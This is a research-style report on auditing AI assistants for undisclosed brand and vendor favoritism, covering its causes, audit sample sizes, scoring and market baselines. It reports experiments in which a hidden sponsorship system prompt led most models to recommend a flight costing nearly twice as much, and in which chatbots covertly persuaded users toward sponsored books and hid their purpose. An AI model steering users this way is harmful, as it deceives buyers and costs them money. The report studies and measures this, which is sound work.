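# Auditing language models for undisclosed brand and vendor favoritism

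## What brand favoritism is and when it counts as undisclosed

Brand favoritism in an AI assistant is a systematic tendency to recommend a company more than a stated baseline would justify. The baseline could be the company's market share, the quality of its products or the behavior of other assistants. People now use assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to compare products, pick software services and make purchases. An assistant usually names a few brands, sometimes only one, while a search engine returns a long list of links. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that shoppers may never consider a brand missing from the answer, even when it fits their needs. Even slight favoritism, repeated across millions of conversations, can shift a lot of spending. Auditors test for it by asking an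 assistant many questions under controlled conditions and comparing its answers with a baseline.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 language models about running shoes in several wordings. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the 42 product categories that Parikh tested, the brand that models recommended differed from the one they gave when asked only to name a brand. The brand they named still appeared in a model's list of suggestions 83% of the time, but it was the final pick only 31% of the time.

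That is probably favoritism toward Brooks when measured against sales, since Parikh describes the named brands as market leaders and the picked ones as mostly niche and specialist, but perhaps not when measured against what a running coach would advise. Nothing in the study suggests that Brooks paid anybody.

### How a brand gets into the answer

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can lead the model to favor some brands. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and so learns which brands appear near which words. Parikh tested the base model (the version that has only been pretrained) behind Tulu 3, an openly released model. When Parikh had it finish the sentence "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" 20 times, it named Firefox 13 times. When the sentence began "A well-known web browser is",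 it named Chrome 10 times out of 20.

Next, in fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. In preference tuning, the developer supplies pairs of answers, with one in each pair labeled as better, and adjusts the model to favor answers like that one. People or other language models can judge which answer is better, and the model can pick up their tastes. In the open models that Parikh followed from stage to stage, brand choices shifted most clearly at preference tuning, although the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

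The company that runs the assistant (the operator) then adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. A shoe retailer could use it to tell the assistant to recommend the retailer's own brand first. Many assistants can also search the web, so the search engine's ranking and the sellers' own marketing copy can influence what they recommend.

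Giving a model a search tool does not necessarily remove the brand preferences it learned in training. In one of Parikh's checks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a search tool but answered in all 42 categories without using it. A model that does search writes its own queries, which can already name brands. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) recorded the searches that GPT-5.5 ran for Italian travel questions. Of the brands it later mentioned, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first search, before it had received any web pages, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth.

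A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different brands on different tries. Even on the bare naming question, the models in Parikh's study repeated their most common answer only 89% of the time. A single recommendation of Brooks is therefore almost no evidence of favoritism. Auditors instead measure rates, the simplest of which is the mention rate, the share of answers in which a brand appears.

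### Four kinds of favoritism

Popularity bias is a tendency to recommend widely known brands more often than lesser-known ones. Monaco and colleagues put Italian shopping questions to three search-capable assistants and sorted 1,176 brands by how often people in Italy looked them up on Google. Brands in the top fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have long disagreed about how much of this to call bias. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no single definition. Some researchers count any emphasis on popular items. Others object only when a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity would warrant, so they would see no bias if a brand with ten times as many customers as a rival were recommended ten times as often.

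Brooks beating Nike is at most a weak counterexample, because Brooks, though a specialist brand, is known to most runners and is still famous compared with the hundreds of names that rarely appear.

Familiarity bias is the narrower advantage that a brand known from training has over an unknown one when their product descriptions are the same. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models sets of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, review count and ingredient description. In each set, one product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a model with no preference would pick it about one time in ten.

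In an experiment by Monaco and colleagues, having a known brand helped a product page rank higher, but having a very well-known one added little. They had four models rank five product pages, and one page dropped 0.44 places when they replaced its real brand and product names with invented ones. When they put other real brands on that page with an invented product name, it did not rank significantly higher under the better-known brands than under the lesser-known ones.

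Affiliation bias is a model's tendency to favor products of its own developer or the developer's partners. When Parikh asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude, Anthropic's own product, in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, so the pattern did not hold for everything a developer offers.

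Software developers can encounter the same bias without asking for a recommendation. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several models wrote code for passing messages between programs, using a type of service that every large cloud company sells. Amazon's model Nova Pro used Amazon's service, and the other models shown used Google's. Catal and colleagues call this vertical integration bias.

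Paid promotion means favoring a company because it pays the operator of the assistant. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, simulated this with a flight-booking assistant. They told the model in its system prompt that some airlines paid the operator a commission, and suggested, without insisting, that it put those airlines first. Given a choice between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The experiment isn't evidence that any airline has such a deal with a real assistant, but it shows that a few lines of hidden text are enough to make most of these models favor a sponsor.

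### Why the rate alone does not reveal the cause

An assistant might recommend Brooks in 60 of every 100 answers about running shoes. That rate could come from runners' forums in the pretraining text, a judge model that scores specialist brands higher, a retailer's commission written into the system prompt, or web pages that Brooks optimized for AI search. The rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

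Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, put the difficulty in a formula. They define the influence of a commercial intervention π on a product x as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context. In words, it is the probability that the assistant recommends the product with the intervention in place, minus the probability without it, for the same user in the same situation. An auditor with only black-box access, meaning the ability to send prompts and read answers, can estimate how the deployed assistant behaves. If it already contains the intervention, that is the first term. The second belongs to a version of the assistant that outsiders usually cannot run.

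Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising, a platform's favoring of its own products, and steering by outsiders who plant text for the model to read. They argue that these have similar observable effects but call for different remedies: disclosure for advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preference, and better security against outsiders. A regulator who guesses the cause from the rate of favoritism could easily choose the wrong remedy.

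A rate alone doesn't show why a model names a brand. Parikh's 92% figure for Claude, for example, is consistent with two explanations. Anthropic might have trained its models to promote the product, or a model that learned in fine-tuning to identify itself as Claude might name Claude because the name is prominent in its training.

### Preference, merit and intent

People who complain that an assistant is "biased toward" a company often combine three claims: that the preference exists, that merit does not justify it, and that somebody intended it or paid for it. Each claim needs its own evidence, since the first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

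To establish that a preference exists, an auditor needs repeated answers, more than one wording of the question and a baseline chosen in advance. The auditor can then test whether the preference is for the brand's name by using a brand swap, which changes only the name on the product between two prompts. Monaco and colleagues concede that observing deployed assistants cannot separate a preference for a brand's name from a preference for its content. Testing for affiliation bias also requires unaffiliated control models, whose developers have no known tie to the companies in question. If those models choose Amazon's service as often as Amazon's model does, the result is not evidence of affiliation bias.

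Lack of merit is harder to show, since it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the assistant. Laboratory tests can build this measure into their design. In the flight experiment, the two options differed mainly in price and sponsorship, so recommending the more expensive one plainly cost the user money. In the skincare experiment, the brand preference was weaker than the 670 out of 670 result suggests. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand clearly better specifications, the models chose it about 97% of the time, and they estimated that an advantage of 0.075 stars in the customer rating was enough to offset the brand preference. Brand worked mostly as a tiebreaker there, which does limited harm to the buyer, though it may do more to a firm that always loses ties.

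Such measures are scarce outside the laboratory. Monaco and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with an independent inventory of real offers, matched on price and specification. Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the services a model favors are technically inferior; Amazon's messaging service, for example, may suit the developer well.

Intent is a fact about people, and the evidence for it is found in contracts, internal messages, system prompts, training records and testimony. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts the standard precedent. American Airlines owned SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.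 This pattern helped bring on antitrust investigations, but testimony of a kind few auditors can count on settled the question of intent. The company's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display was the competitive reason for having built the system.

A paid recommendation can still be good, because the sponsor may sell the best product. Qiu and Mei accept that commercial suggestions can benefit users who are short of time.

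### When favoritism is undisclosed

Favoritism is undisclosed when the user does not learn of it when it affects the answer, whether or not anyone intended it. A person buying shoes can't see an unplanned lean toward Brooks any more than they could see a commission. A general statement on a company's policy page does not count as disclosure here, regardless of how the law treats such statements.

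Users are poor at noticing favoritism. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalog. A random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick one by chance. The share who picked a sponsored title was 22.4% with a conventional search page that moved sponsored books up the results and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3% of the chatbot group reported any steering. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its purpose, that share fell to 14.6%, and sponsored choices fell to 40.7%, still about twice the chance level.

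An open warning and a "Sponsored" label barely helped. With both, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant difference from the unlabeled version. Disclosing favoritism therefore doesn't make it harmless. Because few users noticed the favoritism, a lack of complaints is also poor evidence that an assistant is neutral.

### Whether favoring a known brand is unfair

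The case for equal exposure starts with new firms. A model learns nothing in pretraining about a company founded afterward, however good its product, and an assistant that favors familiar names can keep buyers from hearing about it. Buyers also lose if millions of them hear the same few suggestions. Popularity doesn't reliably track quality either. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) describes how ranking by popularity can reinforce early differences that arose by chance, until popularity no longer matches quality.

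A brand also carries information, however. Erdem and Swait (2016) treat it as a credible signal about a product that lowers the buyer's perceived risk and saves them the effort of researching it. Popularity can also reflect the combined judgments of many independent customers. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) divides popularity bias into a benign part, which reflects the quality of the item, and a harmful part, which comes from people following the crowd. An assistant that preferred a known insurer to an unknown one with an identical brochure would be doing roughly what a careful friend does. That defense is weaker for the skincare test, where the invented products had the same ratings and number of reviews as the real one.

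Brand is a better signal of quality for some products than for others. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that pharmacists choose national-brand headache remedies over store brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer, although the products are physically alike. They attribute a sizable share of the extra that people pay for brands in health products to misinformation and related mistakes, and a much smaller share in most food and drink. An assistant that steers people to branded painkillers is therefore repeating an error that experts mostly avoid, but favoring known brands could be sound advice where quality is hard to judge before buying.

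Some of the harm from favoritism falls on competitors rather than users. Sandvig and colleagues discuss evidence that Google once placed its own health pages first for health-related searches. A person with a worrying symptom might have been equally content with those pages or the Mayo Clinic's, and would have had no reason to object.

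## How many answers an audit needs, and how they are scored

An assistant rarely gives the same list of brands twice, even when asked an identical question. In late 2025, the audience research company SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells AI tracking tools, had about 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, on subjects such as chef's knives and cancer hospitals. The volunteers ran each question 60 to 100 times on every platform, for a total of 2,961 prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. ChatGPT and Google returned the same set of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same brands in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

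An exact match is a strict standard, since a ten-brand list with one substitution counts as a different list. The volunteers also kept their usual settings, which may have added some variation. Individual brands appeared much more consistently than whole lists did. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk about the study, co-founder Rand Fishkin reports that ChatGPT named the City of Hope hospital in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care.

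A brand with a true mention rate of 30% will be missing from a single answer 70% of the time, and from five answers in a row about 17% of the time. One answer that omits a brand therefore doesn't show that AI ignores it, though Fishkin also describes people sending companies a screenshot of one answer as proof.

### Rewording can change more than rerunning

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of repeating a question with the effect of rewording it. The study measured the overlap between lists of recommended brands with the Jaccard similarity, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of six brands that share four have a similarity of 4/8, or 0.5. The models were GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, and each half of the study used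 about 6,000 answers.

Two runs of the same prompt on the same day produced brand lists with an average similarity of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. Cosmetic rewording, such as "top CRM" (customer relationship management software) instead of "best CRM", lowered the average to 0.288. For lists of equal length, that means sharing about 45% of their brands instead of roughly 67% to 76%. The same prompt given to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models produced a similarity of 0.33, so changing a word or two altered the list about as much as switching companies. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

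Similarity fell further, to 0.135, when the new wording added a region or a narrower need, such as "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people". That drop isn't necessarily a fault, because a small startup may need different software. The result for cosmetic rewording is more troubling, though it is based on only about 20 base questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.215 to 0.361.

Other studies found that wording matters less. SparkToro asked 142 people to write their own prompt for choosing headphones for a relative who travels, and almost no two were alike. Yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers, as Search Engine Journal reports. Fishkin found that these rates were similar to those from running one prompt a hundred times. Peec's *Rewording a prompt rarely changes AI brand visibility until similarity drops* analyzed 37,804 answers and found that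 brand mentions stayed stable under moderate rewording but fell by about half once the wording differed enough from the original.

Some of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Jack and colleagues compared pairs of lists, while SparkToro averaged over hundreds of answers, and an average can hold steady while individual lists change a lot. The market probably matters too. Only about 25 headphone brands ever came up, but brand design is a far more crowded field, and every agency had a much lower mention rate. Auditors do better to use many wordings either way, because a single prompt misleads them if wording matters, and spreading the same number of answers over more prompts has little downside even if it doesn't.

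### Which outcome to measure

Besides the mention rate, auditors use three common measures. The first-pick rate is the share of answers in which the assistant puts a brand first or names it as its only choice. Average rank is the brand's mean position in the lists that include it. The citation rate is the share of answers that link to the brand's own website. Each can produce a different winner, as in this invented audit of 100 answers about running shoes:

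| | Answers naming it | Answers placing it first | Average rank when named | Answers citing its website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 90 | 20 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Brand B | 45 | 40 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Brand C | 30 | 5 | 2.8 | 60 |

Almost every answer includes Brand A, but a buyer who takes the top suggestion will more often end up with Brand B. Brand C might publish a good guide to choosing shoes, and the assistant uses it as a source while recommending other companies' products.

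The same gap appears in real data, where ChatGPT named City of Hope in nearly every answer but put it first in only a third of them. Fishkin goes too far in concluding that rank is meaningless and that auditors should ignore it. The order in one answer may be mostly chance, but over hundreds of answers auditors can measure a first-pick rate just as well as a mention rate. The first-pick rate also matters more when an assistant buys on the user's behalf. Average rank is a poorer measure because it leaves out the answers that omit the brand, so a brand's average can improve when the assistant stops including it in lists where it used to come last.

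An answer can mention a brand to warn against its product, so Jack and colleagues recorded mentions and recommendations separately.

Citations also need careful scoring. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) distinguishes a website's share of all citations from its prevalence, the proportion of answers that cite it at least once. For example, if one site is cited five times in each of ten answers and another is cited once in each of fifty, they have the same share, but the first has a fifth of the second's prevalence.

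Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, also reports citation shares from 200 answers about running gear by OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide had 9.5% of citations (95% interval roughly 5.5% to 12.5%), and Runner's World had 6.0% (roughly 4.0% to 8.0%). If the two estimates are independent, the 3.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the sample doesn't establish which site SearchGPT cites more.

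### Extracting brand names from the answers

A program has to find brand names in ordinary prose before it can count them. The simplest programs search for names from a dictionary, which can produce many false matches. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a program that searched for lower-case strings anywhere in the text. It found EY, the accounting firm, in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, because words like "they" and "money" contain those letters. With rules for word boundaries and capital letters, the count fell to 437. In another dataset, 100 of the 117 matches in two models' answers were for "away" and "ember", which are brands of luggage and mugs but also ordinary English words.

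Language models can do the extraction instead. They cope better with names that are also common words, but they make mistakes too. Jack and colleagues had two models read every answer and counted a brand only if both found it. The two models' lists of recommended brands had a similarity of just 0.65 to 0.67. Extraction error may therefore account for some of the apparent variation between reruns, but it also affected the reworded prompts, so it can't easily explain the gap between reruns and reworded prompts.

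Auditors also have to decide what counts as one brand. SparkToro's staff did this by hand, merging "Victorinox Pro" with "Victorinox Fibrox Pro" and counting seven Wüsthof knives in one answer as a single mention of Wüsthof.

To check the extraction, people label a random sample of answers without seeing the program's output. The sample should include answers in which the program found nothing. The auditor then computes precision, the share of the program's matches that are real mentions, and recall, the share of real mentions that the program found. If the corrected count for EY is right, the original program's precision for that brand was at most 15%.

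Auditors should report precision and recall for each brand, because an extraction error that affects one company more than its rivals looks like favoritism. Errors can also change a comparison between groups of users. In one of Żatuchin's datasets, a dictionary count found 11.3 brands per answer when Gemini suggested gifts for men and 12.9 when it suggested gifts for women. When language models extracted the brands from the same answers, the counts were 7.9 and 8.2. Nobody had checked either count against human labels, so it isn't clear that there was a real difference between the groups.

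### The Dice Roll Method

Żatuchin wrote the Dice Roll Method as a standard procedure for audits that repeat the same prompts. Żatuchin is also chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the method.

1. Choose at least two models from different developers. Fix the settings, including a short system prompt and a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is), and log the model version and date of every call.
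2. Run each prompt about ten times as a pilot, and use the results to decide how many runs the full audit needs.
3. Extract the brands, and compare conditions using a mixed model, which allows for the fact that answers to the same prompt resemble each other.
4. Report the size of any difference with a confidence interval.
5. Check whether the assistant's behavior drifted while the data came in.

The mixed model in step 3 predicts how many brands an answer names. In simplified form it is

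log(expected count) = effects under study + prompt + model + prompt-and-model combination

The last three terms give each prompt, each model and each combination of the two its own starting level. Without them, an auditor could mistake ten similar answers to one prompt for ten independent pieces of evidence. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which suits whole numbers that vary widely. An auditor interested in one brand would use a yes-or-no version that records whether the brand is present.

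Żatuchin measures the size of a difference with Cliff's δ, which is the probability that a random answer from one group has a higher count than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower one. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. On the dictionary count, δ between gifts for men and gifts for women was −0.26.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, in which a program redraws the data at random thousands of times, recalculates the result each time and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of those results. For the gift comparison, the interval was −0.57 to 0.14, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. When answers come in groups, such as all the answers to one prompt, the program should redraw whole groups, because redrawing single answers makes the result look more certain than it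 is.

The number of runs depends on a reliability coefficient, G:

G = V_between / (V_between + V_noise / n)

Here V_between is the variance between the true averages of different prompts, V_noise is the variance between repeated answers to one prompt, and n is the number of runs. G is close to 1 when differences between prompts are much larger than the noise. Setting G to 0.80 and solving for n gives n = 4 × V_noise / V_between.

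Żatuchin applied this to 250 distinct questions, asking three models each question five times. V_between was 0.414 and V_noise was 0.080. One run gives a G of 0.84, and five runs give 0.96. Each model on its own needed only one or two runs to reach 0.80. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for different kinds of audit, but those figures came from synthetic data and Żatuchin has withdrawn them.

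The G of 0.96 applies to the number of the 50 tracked brands that an answer names, regardless of which ones. A model that names Nike and Brooks on one run and Adidas and Asics on the next would look perfectly consistent. The figure therefore doesn't mean that five runs are enough to measure how often an assistant recommends Brooks.

G also depends on which prompts the auditor wants to tell apart. Across five versions of a gift question, each with a different recipient, Gemini's V_noise was 0.082, almost the same as before, but V_between was only 0.006. With five runs, G was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52.

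High reliability also does not guarantee that an audit will detect a difference between two conditions. In Żatuchin's simulations of one model and one prompt, an auditor with five runs under each condition would detect even a large difference (a Cliff's δ of 0.474) only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

The drift check splits the runs into an earlier and a later half and tests whether their distributions differ. It found no drift in the gift data, but collecting those data took only 36 minutes. Żatuchin also applied the check to another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered the same political questions 100 times. It flagged 16% of the combinations of question and assigned persona. A second drift test flagged 142 of 180 combinations built from politically neutral control questions. Żatuchin judged that test defective and recommended replacing it.

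The rule for planning runs held up better on outside data. In three datasets from other teams, reliability predicted from the first ten runs was within 0.05 of the observed value in 37 of 39 cases, though none of the datasets was about brands.

### Why new prompts are worth more than repeats

Rates from small samples are very imprecise. Jack and colleagues note that after 30 runs of one prompt, a mention rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Comparing two rates takes even more data than estimating one.

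Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an update to an assistant raised a brand's mention rate from 30% to 36%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of independent answers needed from each version, or arm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64] / (0.36 − 0.30)² ≈ 960

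Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent. Their within-prompt correlation, ρ, is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if the assistant always gives the same result for a given prompt. With m runs of every prompt, the auditor must multiply the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the requirements are:

| Runs per prompt | Answers per arm | Different prompts per arm |
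|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 960 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 720 |
| 10 | 5,280 | 528 |

Running each prompt ten times instead of twice adds more than 3,800 answers but reduces the number of prompts needed by only 192. More runs cannot reduce that number below 480 (960 × 0.5), because repetition removes the noise within prompts but not the differences between them. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts and answers needed.

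Ignoring the correlation between repeated answers makes an estimate look more precise than it is. SparkToro describes a method from Gumshoe.ai that runs ten prompts in seven phrasings on seven models, for a total of 490 combinations. Running each combination once supposedly gives a margin of error of 5 points, and running each 20 times gives 1 point. The 1-point margin is reasonable for those 490 combinations alone. For buyers' questions in general, if ρ is 0.5 within each combination, the margin is about 3 points, and probably larger because there are only ten underlying prompts.

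Research outside brand auditing also supports the preference for new prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. If the total number of answers is fixed but the number of prompts is not, variance is lowest with one answer per prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then for more wordings.

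Good prompts take work to write and check. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculates that on a coding benchmark, repeats become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. By the same reasoning, if ρ is 0.5 and a new prompt costs nine times as much as an answer, the best number of runs per prompt is three. The auditor also needs to run some prompts at least twice to estimate ρ. A sensible starting plan is therefore to run several hundred prompts two or three times each, and to use heavy repetition only when the result for one exact prompt matters.

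### Testing many brands at once

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. If no brand's rate has changed, an auditor who tests 20 brands will get one false alarm on average, and has a 64% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. With the 1,176 brands in Monaco and colleagues' study, the expected number would be about 59. Each extra model or outcome measure also adds tests, so 20 brands, three models and four measures make 240 tests and about 12 false alarms.

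The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 brands, each result has to meet a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting the rise from 30% to 36% would take about 1,830 independent answers per arm instead of 960.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the tests by p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed) and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/20, the next with 5% × 2/20, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that brand and every brand ranked before it. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged brands to 5% or less. That suits a first screening, but before accusing a particular company,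 an auditor should use the stricter threshold or test the flagged brand again on new prompts.

An auditor can avoid most of the penalty for multiple testing by writing down one brand, one outcome measure and one comparison before collecting any data. If the auditor instead picks the most striking of 20 brands after seeing the results, the penalty for testing all 20 still applies.

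## Comparing deployed assistants with market shares and other outside baselines

The most direct way to audit an assistant is to ask it questions that real buyers might ask, such as "Which running shoe should I buy?", without naming any brand. The auditor counts how often the answers recommend each company, converts the counts into shares and divides each share by an outside baseline. This method needs only black-box access and tests the assistant much as users encounter it. However, whether the answers look biased can depend on which baseline the auditor chooses.

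The auditor first has to decide which companies count as competitors. A list compiled from the assistant's own answers omits every company the assistant never names, and those companies may have the most reason to complain. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* starts from outside data on leading brands and market shares, then adds brands that models named in trial runs. This way, a brand the assistant never names gets a score of zero instead of being left out of the audit.

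Auditors also need to convert mention rates into shares of all mentions before comparing them with market shares, because one answer can name several brands. Suppose a brand with 20% of the market appears in 60% of answers, and each answer names five brands. The brand then accounts for 12% of all mentions, which is 0.6 times its market share. Dividing 60 by 20 would wrongly suggest that the assistant recommends it three times too often.

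### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Past purchases are a good guide to what this buyer needs | The question may concern only one segment of the market |
| Search volume | People search most for the brands that suit them | It includes searches for other products, customer service and bad news |
| Expert or benchmark ratings | The raters value what the buyer values | Different rankings disagree, and many products have no rating |
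| Professionals' choices | Professionals choose well and freely | Habit, marketing and purchasing rules influence them too |
| Equal exposure | The options are interchangeable | The result depends on how many options are on the list |
| Other assistants' answers | The other assistants don't share the bias | Models trained on similar text may favor the same brands |

A software company might have 20% of its whole market but get 35% of an assistant's first picks. That ratio, 35/20 or 1.75, looks like strong favoritism. But if the auditor asked only about software for small firms, and the company has 32% of that segment, the relevant ratio is 35/32, or about 1.1. With 400 independent answers, the margin of error on the 35% is nearly 5 percentage points, so the second ratio could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 1.24, and the remaining gap may be due to chance.

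*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) provides a real example of the same problem. It measured how often several models named consulting firms. Deloitte appeared in 75% of answers and McKinsey in 73%, although Deloitte ranked first in size and McKinsey sixth. McKinsey also tended to come earlier in the answers, averaging 0.56 to Deloitte's 0.33 on a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. For a question about business strategy, McKinsey's share of strategy consulting would be a fairer baseline than firm size, because Deloitte also does a great deal of audit, tax and technology work. Using firm size makes the results look like favoritism toward McKinsey.

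Even the right segment share is a questionable target for advice, because matching it can make the advice less accurate. Suppose brand A is best for 40% of buyers, and brands B and C are each best for 30%. An adviser who knows nothing about the person asking should name A every time and will be right 40% of the time. A's ratio of recommendation share to segment share would be 100/40, or 2.5. An adviser who picked brands at random in proportion to those shares would have a ratio of 1 for every brand but would be right only 34% of the time.

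A ratio of 2.5 can still do harm. If an assistant gives millions of people the same best guess, B and C lose customers whom they would have served better. The assistant could avoid much of this by asking what the buyer needs or suggesting several brands.

### Search volume and the Italian audit

Monaco and colleagues used Google searches as their baseline. They chose 80 search phrases that named no brand, 20 each for insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. A language model turned each phrase into a question, such as "Which motorbike liability insurance should I choose?" On October 14, 2026, they asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar these questions in Italian.

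Each model answered each question ten times under each of eight conditions. Web search was on or off, and the question came either alone or after one of three buyer personas (short descriptions of the person asking). This produced 80 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 19,200 answers. Another language model extracted the brand names. In a hand check of 30 answers, 96% of the extracted names were correct, and the model missed about 1% of the brands.

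The sample was the 1,176 brands that at least one model had named five or more times in a sector. Brands in the least popular fifth appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, compared with 1.2% to 5.3% for the most popular fifth, depending on the model. With search on, the most popular fifth had 1.4 to 2.8 times the average rate of both mentions and citations of their websites. Popularity correlated significantly and positively with mention rate in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, sector and search setting. The exception was Perplexity on travel without search.

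Whether this amounts to bias depends on the definition. Popular brands got more exposure, but not nearly in proportion to their popularity. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in only about 0.9 more answers per hundred, roughly half the average brand's mention rate. If bias means more exposure than a brand's popularity warrants, there is probably none here, and there may even be a bias against popular brands.

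Search volume is a rough measure of a brand's position in a particular market. Among the brands the assistants often mentioned for men's perfume, Zara had the most searches, presumably because of its clothes. Monaco and colleagues describe the top brands as market-dominant, but they measured searches rather than sales.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without web search, on five categories that included cordless drills and cat food. Brands with more search interest and online discussion ranked higher in the answers, but there was little evidence that rank followed conventional brand popularity. The models also left out many established brands, and Parikh's models often passed over market leaders when asked to pick. The Italian results are therefore better evidence that assistants favor brands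 people look up than that they favor brands with high sales.

The size of the tilt also depends on which brands are in the sample. Monaco and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate list for each model, limited to brands that the model had named at least ten times. A tenfold difference in searches was then associated with about 1.6 more mentions per hundred answers, instead of 0.9. None of these lists includes brands that the assistants never named.

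Web search made almost no difference on average. Mentions rose by 0.87 per hundred answers for each tenfold increase in search volume with web search off, and by 0.89 with it on (95% interval for the difference, −0.03 to 0.07). Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls in which it could, and the increase was smaller in those calls, though the questions that triggered a search may have differed from the rest. But GPT-5.5 and Perplexity almost always searched, and their overall averages also changed little.

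Those averages hide some changes within sectors. Search strengthened the tilt for insurance on GPT-5.5 and Perplexity, and weakened it for travel on GPT-5.5 and for sport on Perplexity. Perplexity almost never named an insurer without search, so its insurance answers could hardly show a tilt until search was on.

Buyer personas weakened the tilt toward brands with more searches. Without a persona, a tenfold difference in searches was associated with 0.98 more mentions per hundred answers. This fell to 0.80 for a persona described as a parent who was buying a first insurance policy and wanted to spend as little as possible, and to 0.85 for a buyer with a different attitude to price. For a third persona, with a different life stage or level of experience, the figure was 0.89, but this change was not significant.

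The effect was uneven. Only 12 of the 36 comparisons for individual models and sectors were significant, although 11 of those showed a weaker tilt. In sport, the thrifty persona reduced GPT-5.5's figure from 1.64 to 1.04. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the assistant match brands to a budget and profile instead of listing the best-known names. If so, audits that use only bare questions overstate the popularity bias that people face when they explain what they need.

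### Equal exposure and the ChoiceEval audit

Equal exposure is the easiest baseline to apply because it requires no outside data. It suited Chu and Hou's skincare test because the ten products differed only in name, but real companies rarely sell identical products.

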